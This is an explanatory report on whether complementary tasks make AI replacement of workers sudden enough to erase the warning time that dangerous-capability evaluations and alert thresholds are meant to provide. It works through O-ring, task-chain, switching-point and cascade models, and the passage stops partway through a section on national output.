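# Do complementary tasks erase the warning time that AI capability tests are meant to give?

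## What warning is a capability test supposed to give?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do under set conditions. The tester picks problems (such as biology questions or a practice network to break into), limits the tools and time the system may use, and scores the result. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Developers and governments run these tests largely to learn of an ability early enough to prepare before it has large effects.

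Some economic models of automation cast doubt on this hope. Most jobs combine tasks that are worth little without one another, so an AI system that can do nearly all of them may replace nobody until it masters the last one, and then replace a great many people at once. If that is right, test scores could climb for years while employment hardly changed, and the eventual change could come too fast for anyone to act on the scores. A similar worry applies to dangerous abilities, because an attack with a weapon or on a computer network also combines several tasks.

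### Tests as an alarm

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes set out how capability tests could guard against the worst outcomes. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), starts from the fact that training can give general-purpose models skills that their developers did not seek, some of them harmful. It lists nine harmful skills, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons and the ability to build further AI systems. It defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption.

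The warning was supposed to come from testing weaker models. Before a large training run, a developer would test its earlier models and smaller experimental ones, and try to forecast from the results what the large model could do. It would test again at intervals during training and before release, and continue testing afterwards. If a result was worrying, the developer might study the problem, change the training method, train a smaller model instead, or stop.

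A capability test gives warning only if scores start to rise before models reach the danger threshold, the level of ability at which new safeguards must already be in place. A test that every model fails completely until one passes gives no notice. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted tests that span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could follow progress towards the threshold. The need for early notice is also the reason for setting an alert level, a lower level of ability that triggers preparation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" of this sort.

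The 2023 plan assigned testing to developers, outside researchers with access to the models, and independent auditors. Governments now test too. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities. The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Access for outsiders is still contentious. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had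 found most informative.

Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on capability tests, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than a hundred experts. The survey also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out any given harmful capability. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, which gives little reassurance that a model lacks the capability.

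An alarm is still appealing because policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. A trusted warning that came early enough would make that choice easier.

### Counting the days

Warning time is the time between a test signal and the effect that the signal should warn of. Usable warning time is warning time minus the time people need to notice the signal, decide and act.

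In an invented example, a developer's new model reaches the alert level on a test of hacking ability on 1 March 2027, and a successor will cross the danger threshold and go into use on 1 September. The warning time is 184 days. But the testers need three weeks to confirm the result, the company's leadership needs four weeks to decide what to do, and engineers need sixteen weeks to build the new safeguards. That makes 161 days, so the safeguards are ready on 9 August and the usable warning time is 23 days. If progress were a little faster and the successor arrived on 1 July, the usable warning time would be minus 39 days, even though the test gave its alert on the same day and measured the same thing just as accurately.

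Other fields that depend on alarms have run into this distinction. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) argues that studies of crop disease usually report accuracy and similar scores, which do not show whether an alert came before the outbreak or by how many days. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), which deals with hidden attacks on industrial plants, bases its warnings on how long operators need to take precautions. The first warning comes when a possible attack could do damage within that time. A second, more urgent warning comes when the attack could do damage so soon that only more drastic measures are left. By the same reasoning, the alert level for an AI ability would depend on how slowly the institution reacts as well as how dangerous the ability is.

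### One job, five tasks

The economic half of the problem concerns complementary tasks, where doing one badly lowers the value of the others. A pharmacist, for example, reads a prescription, checks it against the patient's other medicines, counts out the tablets, labels the bottle, and hands it over after making sure that this is the right patient and that the patient understands the dose. If the bottle goes to the wrong person, the result is worse than handing over no bottle, even if the tablets were counted and labelled perfectly.

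Suppose an AI system attached to a counting machine does the first four tasks flawlessly but cannot do the handover at all. It scores 80% on a test that gives each task equal marks, yet it cannot serve any customers on its own. The handover is the bottleneck task, the one that currently limits overall output, so getting better at reading or counting changes nothing until the handover improves too. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), which tries to measure how much of each occupation AI could take over, uses almost the same example, with four trivial actions that each score 1 and one impossible action that scores 0. The average would be 0.8, but the study uses the minimum, which is 0.

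The pharmacists' jobs could be lost even before AI can do the handover. If the five tasks take equal time and the AI system does four of them, one pharmacist doing only handovers can serve as many patients as five pharmacists did before. Whether the other four keep their jobs depends on how many more patients come and what other work the owner can find for them. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* itself uses the minimum only within a task. It scores a whole occupation by taking a weighted average over the tasks, so an occupation with one impossible task still gets a partial score. Each modeller has to assume how strongly the parts of a job depend on one another, and at what level, and this assumption can change the results considerably.

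### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The ability of AI systems rises steadily.
2. Most work needs many tasks done together.
3. AI replaces the people who do a job only when it can do the last of those tasks.
4. So the effects arrive suddenly, even though ability rose steadily.
5. So capability tests give too little notice of the effects.

The claim that ability grows steadily is empirical, and the latest evidence for it is mixed. METR estimates the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. According to Newsroom America's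 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had the length of tasks doubling every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider a single one useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady curve is therefore best established for work that a computer can check. The argument depends on the curve for the last task, which may well be a matter of judgment, and a smooth average over many tasks does not show how ability at that one task grows.

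The economic claims about complementary tasks and the replacement of workers have a respectable basis in the "O-ring" theory of production, in which one failure can ruin the product. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on that theory and cites work by Gans and Goldfarb (2026) in which automation is "lumpy". As the pharmacy example shows, though, "only when it can do the last task" is a strong claim. The argument would still have some force if most of the replacement waited for the last few tasks.

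Whether a test gives too little notice depends on how fast somebody can respond, so the conclusion about notice concerns governance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point, that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether the findings inform release decisions. Responses can be very slow. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government testers inside AI companies. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If task lengths kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

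### Which effects, and how sudden?

People who make this argument often conflate the replacement of workers with the arrival of a dangerous ability. In this report, replacement (or substitution) means that AI does work people were paid to do, so fewer people are employed to do it.

Labour-market effects come about through the separate decisions of many employers and show up in employment figures. But a dangerous ability can matter as soon as one model has it and one person misuses it. Bengio and colleagues list labour-market effects under "systemic risks", and cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use".

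The 2023 proposal dealt only with the second kind. Shevlane and colleagues left out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, reasoning that testing a model reveals less about them. Shevlane (2023) repeated the caveat in the public announcement, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. The designers therefore did not promise that dangerous-capability evaluations would predict a wave of redundancies.

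A bottleneck can also preserve a job without preventing an attack. A pharmacist stays employed by doing the one task that AI cannot, but an attacker who can do the missing task can go ahead with the attack. Shevlane and colleagues noted that the user, or other people the user hires, can sometimes supply a missing capability. The economics of jobs is therefore not enough to explain the danger.

"Sudden" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a steep curve, a true jump, or a change that nobody expected. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. That growth is steep but continuous, so a tester who measures often enough can track it. If the alert level is a quarter of the danger threshold, the warning time is two doublings, or eight months. If the quantity doubled every two months instead, the warning time would be four months.

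When a capability appears in a true jump, there are no intermediate levels to measure. Shevlane and colleagues listed this among the limits of their own scheme, since some capabilities emerge only in larger models and tests on smaller ones are a poor guide to them.

Whether a capability comes as a surprise depends on what observers already know about the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance. The model itself had not changed. Its testers had missed this potential, and they might have found it sooner with better methods.

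The argument mixes these meanings. Its economics supports a jump in employment as AI ability rises smoothly. Its conclusion about notice holds only if the jump is a surprise or the response is very slow, and a jump need not be a surprise. Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI system gains two points a month on a test of handovers, and the chain's switching point, the quality at which its best choice changes from people to AI, is 90. A score of 70 then gives ten months' notice, even if every branch switches in the same week. There is no such notice if nobody knows the switching point or if the test leaves out handovers. A chain that tested only reading, checking, counting and labelling would see a perfect score throughout those ten months.

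## How can a small gain in quality change who does a whole job?

The score of 90 at which the pharmacy chain switched from people to AI was an assumption made for the example. A real switching point depends on the price of the finished product, what people and machines cost, and how much one badly done task damages the rest. Economists modeled that damage long before anyone applied the model to AI.

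### Multiplying qualities

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) tries to explain why workers in rich countries produce so much more than workers in poor ones. Its model is named after the O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of n tasks, and each task has a quality q, the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does that task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker always takes 5% off the value, or that the worker does the task perfectly 19 times in 20 and ruins the product the other time. If we leave out capital, expected output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together.

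With ten tasks each at quality 0.90, the product keeps 0.35 of its full value. It keeps 0.60 at quality 0.95 and 0.90 at quality 0.99, so a 10% gain in quality, from 0.90 to 0.99, multiplies the product's value by about 2.6. The rise is steep but has no jumps. The product keeps 0.43 of its full value at quality 0.92 and 0.48 at 0.93, so anyone who measured the finished product along the way would see its value rising.

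The minimum rule from the pharmacy example is stricter than multiplication, and Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, applies a similar idea to whole economies. Under the minimum rule, ten tasks at 0.90 yield 0.90, so an even improvement across all tasks raises output only by the same amount. Suppose instead that nine tasks have quality 0.99 and the tenth has 0.50. Perfecting the nine adds nothing under the minimum rule but raises output from 0.46 to 0.50 under multiplication. Multiplication has no single bottleneck in the strict sense, because a 1% gain in any task raises output by 1%.

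The steepness of the curve for a real job is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Kremer remarks that a waiter could be modelled as doing one task at 0.97 or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the money) at about 0.99 each, so the number of tasks is partly the modeller's choice. He also considers raising the whole product to a power below 1. With ten tasks and a power of one tenth, the three outputs above become 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so output no longer rises steeply with quality. Kremer leaves the choice between these versions to evidence, and expects the answer to differ between industries. A backup, such as a second pilot, also makes the first worker's mistakes less damaging, which is the opposite of what the basic model assumes.

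The model's more important feature for automation is that doing one task well raises the value of doing the others well. Kremer used this to explain why firms group skilled workers together. It also means the return on automating one task depends on who or what does the others.

### Why a firm may automate two tasks or none

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, let machines take over some of the tasks in a job of this kind. Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, set out the algebra. A worker has h hours and spreads them evenly over n tasks. Each hour adds a units of quality, so each task has quality a·h/n. The firm can give any task to a machine that delivers quality θ for a rent of r. If it gives away k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n−k tasks that remain, and output becomes

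θ^k × (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k).

Gans and Goldfarb call the effect in the second factor "focus". The worker has more time for each remaining task and so does it better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, this improves the whole product.

Suppose a worker does a job's four tasks, each at quality 1. If a machine of quality θ takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Their combined quality rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37, so output is 2.37θ. This exceeds the original output of 1 whenever θ is above 0.42, so even a machine less than half as good as the worker can raise output. To account for the cost of machines, the table assumes that a unit of output sells for 1 and that each machine rents for 1.4.

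| Tasks automated | Output | Left after rent, θ = 0.96 | Left after rent, θ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.37θ | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4θ² | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 4θ³ | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| 4 | θ⁴ | −4.75 | −4.68 |

The firm does best with no machines at θ = 0.96 and with two at θ = 0.98. The switch comes at about 0.975, and one machine alone never pays for itself along the way. Near θ = 1, the first machine adds 1.37 to output, slightly less than its rent, but the second adds 1.63. A manager who considered the tasks one at a time would reject the first machine and never consider the second. This is why Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly.

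A lower machine rent can cause the same switch. At θ = 0.95, the firm automates nothing when the rent is 1.4 and two tasks when it is 1.3. A capability evaluation would give the same result in both cases, because only the rent differs.

The worker still has the job and may well be earning more. At θ = 1.1, a worker with two machines produces 4.84, which leaves 2.04 after rent, about twice what the worker produced alone. The firm can therefore afford a higher wage, but whether it pays one depends on how many other people could do the remaining work. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and spends the time on harder diagnoses.

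A third machine becomes worthwhile at about θ = 1.23. The worker then has one task left and does it at quality 4, so a fourth machine must be much better to replace the worker. If the wage is 1, this happens at about θ = 4.01, when the machine is about four times as good as the worker originally was.

In this example, the worker's value to the firm peaks and starts to decline well before the job ends. From about θ = 1.54, the firm could cover its rent with four machines and no worker, so it can bargain with the worker knowing it has an alternative. The most it would pay to keep the worker is then 4θ³ − θ⁴ + 1.4, which rises to 28.4 at θ = 3, then falls to 22.8 at θ = 3.5 and 1.4 at θ = 4. Gans is more cautious about real wages, and says only that they become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

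All this assumes that quality can rise without limit, which seems wrong for many tasks. Once a pharmacist has given the right bottle to the right patient and explained the dose, another half hour of explanation adds very little. In Kremer's definition, quality has a maximum of 1, where the product keeps its full value.

Suppose the worker already does all four tasks at quality 1 and neither people nor machines can do better. Focus then achieves nothing. The product is worth at most 1, so a rent of 1.4 could never pay. Let the rent be 0.1 per machine and the wage 0.8. The firm keeps 0.2 with a worker and no machines, and θ⁴ − 0.4 with four machines and no worker, so it does better with the machines once θ passes 0.88. Replacing only some of the tasks never pays, because the firm would pay for machines on top of the wage and get a slightly worse product. At the same prices but without the ceiling,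 the worker would stay until θ was about 3.99. The ceiling therefore ends the job at a much lower θ, and replaces a series of steps with one jump from no machines to four.

That jump also depends on the four machines being equally good. Suppose the worker can use freed hours to make other units, three machines have quality 0.95, and the fourth has only 0.50. The firm automates three tasks at once and then needs only a quarter as much human labor per unit. It automates the fourth task, and needs no workers, once that machine's quality reaches about 0.88. If sales stay the same, three quarters of the human work is gone before the firm automates this bottleneck task. Real AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so this uneven case seems more realistic.

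### One check for several steps

The time it takes to check AI output can also cause a sudden change in how work is divided between people and AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* treats a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. A worker can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. If AI does several neighbouring steps, called a chain, the worker checks only the result of the last one. When the check finds a failure, the AI tries the whole chain again, and the only extra human time is for another check. The expected human time for a chain is therefore the time for one check divided by the product of its steps' success rates.

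Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes half an hour, and AI succeeds at each step with probability q. Checking every step separately takes 1.5/q hours on average, while running the steps as a single chain and checking only the final result takes 0.5/q³. The single chain is quicker once q passes about 0.58. At q = 0.5, the chain takes four hours and separate checks take three, because the AI often has to restart the whole chain. At q = 0.9, the chain takes 41 minutes and separate checks take 100.

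The worker can also check a chain of two steps and then check the third step on its own. If each step takes an hour by hand, the best plan is to do everything by hand when q is below 0.50, make two checks when q is between 0.50 and about 0.62, and make one check when q is higher. This option replaces one large reorganisation with two smaller ones.

At a reliability of 0.62, where the firm reorganises the job, the two best arrangements both take about 2.1 hours of human time, so the worker's total hours do not jump. But the worker abruptly starts spending those hours differently, and they fall faster as reliability improves further. One more percentage point of reliability saves about three minutes of work just below the switching point and about six just above it. The same pattern holds generally in the short-run version of the model, where human time is the only cost, because the firm always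 picks the cheapest arrangement and so switches where two smooth cost curves cross.

Chains can also include a step that people do better. In one worked example from the paper, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and doing that step by hand would take a person about half as long as prompting and checking the AI until it gets the step right. Yet giving all three steps to AI takes the least human time, 15.6 units, against 35.4 if each step goes to whoever does it better. This is because the first step is slow for a person and very reliable for AI, and having a person do the middle step would break the chain. An evaluator who looked for warning signs by comparing people with AI on each step would have wrongly marked the middle step as safe from automation.

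The evidence that firms already work like this is suggestive but thin. The study combined O\*NET, a database of the tasks in more than 850 American occupations, with records of what people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. It counted neighbouring tasks done by AI as one chain. The average chain was short, at 1.45 tasks, but longer than if the tasks were shuffled at random. In a separate collection of business processes the average was 1.16, also longer than chance would produce. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about four to six percentage points more likely to go to AI if AI also did the task next to it.

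O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply one. For the business processes, practitioners had written down the order, but the researchers had to take the AI labels from the most similar O\*NET tasks, and as a result only 4% of the steps were marked as done by AI. The paper's theoretical model also predicts that firms use less AI where the suitable steps are scattered among unsuitable ones. The researchers found this pattern in the business processes but could not detect it in the occupations. All these results are correlations at a single point in time. They fit the idea of chains, but the researchers did not observe any firm reaching a switching point, so the results are not evidence of how suddenly firms reorganise.

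Philip Trammell, an economist, has proposed another reason why the last few tasks may matter most. People learn from one task how to do the next. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, the programmer understands it less well and may take twice as long to debug it, which would cancel out the time saved. In Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way has little or no effect on output, partly because workers keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the rest has a much larger effect.

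### Why exposure scores mislead

People who want to know which jobs AI threatens usually start with an exposure index, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with. A paper by Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. They estimated that around 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could see at least half affected. As Imas and his co-author point out, Eloundou and colleagues made clear that they measured where AI could be involved in a job, not whether it could do the job, but many readers take an exposure of 80% to mean that 80% of the job will disappear.

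Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks are complementary, adding up the exposed ones overstates how many people will lose their jobs, because it leaves out the extra value of the work that remains. In the four-task example, the worker with two machines has an exposure of at least 50% but is worth more to the firm than before. Adding up exposed tasks would be a reasonable way to forecast if the tasks were separate.

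I would not conclude that the indices always err in that direction, though, and the sources give reasons to think they do not.

In the chain example, AI takes over a step at which it usually fails, and an exposure index would count that step as unexposed. The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes two jobs made of the same four steps, two of which suit AI. The cheapest plan uses no AI if the suitable steps alternate with the others, but uses AI for both suitable steps if they are next to each other. An exposure index would give the two jobs the same score.

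Gans also draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, in which automation's effect on pay and employment depends on whether it removes the expert or the routine part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the most demanding part, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while pay falls.

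### Does the job vanish overnight?

A reader commenting on Imas's essay concludes from the O-ring model that firms will leave a job of twenty tasks alone until somebody else has automated nineteen of them, then automate the last one and displace the workers overnight. The reader warns office workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

The prediction extends an argument that Imas and his co-author make about the number of tasks in a job, which they call its dimensionality. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task. If people still have to do nineteen others, the firm keeps its workers, but if this is the last task, the firm saves the whole wage bill and so has a much stronger reason to invest. The essay therefore expresses more concern about America's roughly three million truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants,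 who combine at least seven or eight tasks.

This reasoning works best for firms that, unlike the pharmacy, cannot share the remaining work among fewer people. If an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers whose job consists of twenty tasks of equal length, each task it automates saves fifty wages, as long as the number of claims stays the same. The insurer therefore has no reason to wait, and its workforce shrinks in small steps. A small office with one claims handler cannot cut staff this way, because after automating one task it still needs a person to do the other nineteen.

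Large firms may also be unable to divide a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives the example of a professor who wipes the board between topics. A university could pay somebody else less to do it, but handing over in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, treat this cost of separating tasks as central to how AI affects an occupation. Where it is high, the comment's prediction is more plausible. Kremer's problem with the waiter also applies here, because driving a truck can be counted as one task or a dozen. The number of tasks is therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast unless one also knows which of them a single machine could take over together.

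How customers respond to lower prices matters at least as much as the structure of the job. When automation lowers the price, people buy more. The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. The table shows how employment in a job, starting from 100, would change as automation spreads if the machines cost nothing, the price fell in line with the human work in each unit, and firms could share out the remaining work freely.

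| Share of the work automated | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a demand elasticity of 0.5, nine tenths of the jobs have gone by the time AI does 99% of the work, so employment figures would have given plenty of notice. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows tenfold and then falls to zero when AI takes over the last task. The comment's cliff therefore appears in the occupations whose employment figures looked healthiest. The tenfold rise is surely exaggerated, since demand for most things eventually grows more slowly, and employment would then start to fall before AI took over the last task. But the general pattern is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use job losses as an early sign.

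Profits are no better as a warning sign. By definition, a firm at a switching point earns the same profit under its old arrangement as under its new one. In the example with a quality ceiling, the firm earns a profit of 0.2 per unit both just before and just after θ reaches 0.88, even though it has no workers afterward. Its wage bill falls from 0.8 to zero, its rent rises from zero to 0.4, and the value of its product falls from 1 to 0.6.

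Because of that indifference, small obstacles can also delay the switch. If severance pay and new software temporarily add 0.1 to the cost of each unit, the switching point moves from 0.88 to about 0.91. When quality rises by 0.01 a month, the switch comes more than three months later. In a related model of where one job ends and the next begins, Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that smooth technical change usually shifts the content of jobs gradually, and that firms save very little by adjusting the boundaries. Abrupt reorganisation comes when machines have standardised interfaces, or when the number of separate jobs changes.

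Testers would find the switching point hard to predict because it depends on things that no capability evaluation measures, such as the wage. The firm would switch at θ = 0.84 if the wage were 0.9 instead of 0.8, and at about 0.91 if it were 0.7. If θ rose by 0.01 a month, an outsider who knew the wage only to within 0.1 could be wrong about the date by three or four months in either direction. The firm knows what it pays, so it could work out its switching point much more closely.

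## Do many separate jumps add up to a sudden change in the economy?

A firm that replaces a whole team in one week barely changes a country's employment figures. An economy has thousands of occupations and millions of firms, and if their switching points are far apart, many sudden switches add up to a gradual change. The speed of substitution across the economy therefore depends less on how abruptly each firm switches than on how many firms switch at around the same time.

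### Adding up the switching points

Suppose that one number measures AI quality and that every job has a switching point somewhere on that scale. The share of jobs that switch in a year is then the year's rise in AI quality multiplied by the share of jobs per unit of quality whose switching points lie at the level AI has reached. A year of slow progress can therefore switch more jobs than a year of fast progress, if the switching points are closer together in the range AI moves through.

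Suppose the switching points follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose middle 80% spans about 2.56 standard deviations. If one standard deviation equals two years of AI progress, the middle 80% of jobs switch over 5.1 years. If it equals a quarter of a year, they switch over 0.64 years, although each firm switches just as abruptly in both cases.

| | Standard deviation of two years | Standard deviation of a quarter of a year |
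|---|---|---|
| Time from 1% of jobs switched to 10% | 2.1 years | 3.1 months |
| Time from 10% to 50% | 2.6 years | 3.8 months |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 5.1 years | 7.7 months |
| Jobs switching per month at the peak | 1.7% | 13% |

With the wide spread, the first job losses give useful warning. A government that noticed when a tenth of jobs had switched would have more than two and a half years before half had switched. With the narrow spread, it would have about 117 days. The developer in the earlier example needed 161 days to respond to a test result, and a government that took as long would finish about 44 days after half the jobs had switched.

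Both standard deviations are assumptions. Exposure indices cannot provide the real figure because they do not include the quality at which a firm would switch. Differences in pay alone must create some spread. In the earlier example of a job with a quality ceiling, firms that pay wages of 0.9 and 0.7 would replace people in identical jobs about seven months apart. If AI progressed twice as fast, that gap and every duration in the table would halve.

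### What could bring the dates together

Many jobs may depend on the same skill that AI still lacks. A hypothetical economy has a hundred occupations, each with some tasks of its own. From the start of 2027 to the end of 2036, AI masters these tasks at a steady pace, for ten occupations a year. If nothing else mattered, ten occupations would switch to AI every year.

Now suppose that all hundred occupations also require one common skill, such as noticing one's own mistakes during a long piece of work, and that AI acquires it at the start of 2033. No occupation switches for six years. Then sixty switch at once, and the other forty follow at ten a year. If AI had acquired the skill at the start of 2029, only twenty would have switched together. The jump grows with the delay because, in the meantime, AI meets all the other requirements of more occupations.

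General-purpose AI makes this pattern more plausible than it was for older machines, which mostly did one kind of work each. A developer that trains the missing skill into a model can offer it to all its customers on the same day. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) points out that these customers rent the capability and pay by usage, so they don't have to build or buy anything like a factory. Prices can also fall for all customers at once, because a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more of them.

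But the occupations may need the common skill to different degrees. A firm that drafts advertisements can tolerate more undetected mistakes than one that calculates drug doses. If AI gradually gets better at catching its mistakes, the advertising firm switches first, and the two no longer switch at the same time. A large jump happens only if the skill improves very quickly or most occupations need it to about the same standard.

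*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) predicts a sharp threshold for every task. In its model, an organisation gives the whole task to either a person or an AI system, whichever has the lower total of direct cost and a penalty for risk. For AI, the penalty covers errors, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation. Suppose the total is $30 for a person and $32 for AI, made up of a $20 direct cost and a $12 penalty. The organisation gives the task to the person. If better reliability then cuts the penalty to $9, AI's total falls to $29 and the organisation moves the whole task to AI.

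Banerjee and Singh write that this explains why replacement by AI appears sudden, but they offer no data on actual replacements, and their result depends on the assumption that costs rise in proportion to the amount of work. They acknowledge in a remark on the theorem that other cost functions, or extra constraints on the organisation, can make substitution gradual. For example, suppose AI becomes harder to oversee as it does more of the task, so that oversight adds $10 × q² when AI does a share q. If AI would otherwise cost c dollars for the whole task, including risk, the share that minimises total cost is (30 − c)/20, which rises smoothly from zero to the whole task as c falls from $30 to $10.

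Even perfectly sharp thresholds don't have to produce a sudden change across the economy, because organisations in the same model weigh the risks differently. Compliance may matter most in health care and reputation in customer service, so an AI system would cross the thresholds in those two sectors at different times.

### When one firm's layoffs lead to another's

The analysis so far treats each firm's decision separately. But one firm's workers are other firms' customers, and Banerjee and Wang show how this can turn separate decisions into a cascade. They model a local service economy in which every firm uses AI, but some keep a full team alongside it while others let it replace part of the team. Firms with a full team earn more from each extra customer, because people can tailor the service and check it, but they must pay the whole team even when business is slow.

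The paper's central case is easiest to follow with a total payroll of $100 million. Firms take in $200 million from customers whose spending does not depend on local wages, plus 61 cents for every dollar they pay their workers. When every firm has a full team, the market is worth $261 million. Full teams earn firms an extra amount equal to 15% of the market, or $39.2 million. If automation would save 37.5% of the payroll, or $37.5 million, firms do slightly better by keeping their workers.

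If all firms automate, the payroll falls to $62.5 million and the market to about $238 million. Full teams would then earn only $35.7 million extra, less than the $37.5 million they cost, so no firm would gain by rehiring. The same technology supports two stable outcomes, with a tipping point when about 52% of firms have full teams. Below that share, the market is too small for the remaining firms to keep their full teams, so they automate too.

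A small improvement in AI could start the slide. If it cut the advantage of a full team from 15 cents to 14.3, firms would automate even in the large market. Restoring the advantage to 15 cents afterwards would not bring the jobs back, because firms in the smaller market would rehire only if the advantage exceeded about 15.7 cents. Expectations can also start the slide. A firm that can reorganise only occasionally may automate today because it expects others to do so before it can reorganise again.

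A cascade like this can continue after AI has stopped improving, which would be awkward for anyone who relies on capability evaluations. But it would take time. If each firm gets a chance to reorganise once a year on average, the share of firms with full teams would halve about every eight months.

Two stable outcomes are possible only within a narrow range. In the central case, automation must replace between 35.9% and 39.2% of the team. Below that range, firms keep their people whatever other firms do, and above it, they automate whatever other firms do. The range is 0.8 percentage points wide in the scenario with the weakest feedback and 7.9 points wide in the one with the strongest. Falling wages make people cheaper to keep, and with the strongest wage response in Banerjee and Wang's tables, the central range shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.2. It narrows further if people who lose their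 jobs quickly find new ones nearby. Banerjee and Wang took the ratio of sales to payroll from the US economic census, but the 15-cent advantage is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

Differences between firms weaken the feedback as well. If firms have slightly different costs, the effect of the feedback depends on p, the density of firms close to indifference multiplied by the strength of the feedback. As long as p is below 1, the feedback multiplies the effect of a small initial push by 1/(1 − p), so it doubles the effect when p is 0.5 and increases it tenfold when p is 0.9. A true cascade happens only if p exceeds 1 somewhere along the way. Lost spending is therefore most likely to set off a cascade where firms' switching points are already close together.

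The related model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) produces too much automation without any tipping. A firm that automates keeps all the wage savings but bears only a small part of the loss in sales, while its competitors bear the rest. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. It automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the spending lost per automated task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate as the firm automates more of them. The share must lie between 0 and 1.

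In one illustrative case, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, there are very many firms, and they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Even so, automation rises in proportion as AI gets cheaper. Each firm goes straight from automating nothing to automating everything only when k is zero, so that every task is equally easy to automate. A sudden jump across the economy likewise comes from switching points being alike.

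### Why national output might hardly react

Someone watching for large-scale substitution might look at economic output instead of jobs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives reasons to expect that measure to be of very little use. In its model, the economy is a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms give a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply.

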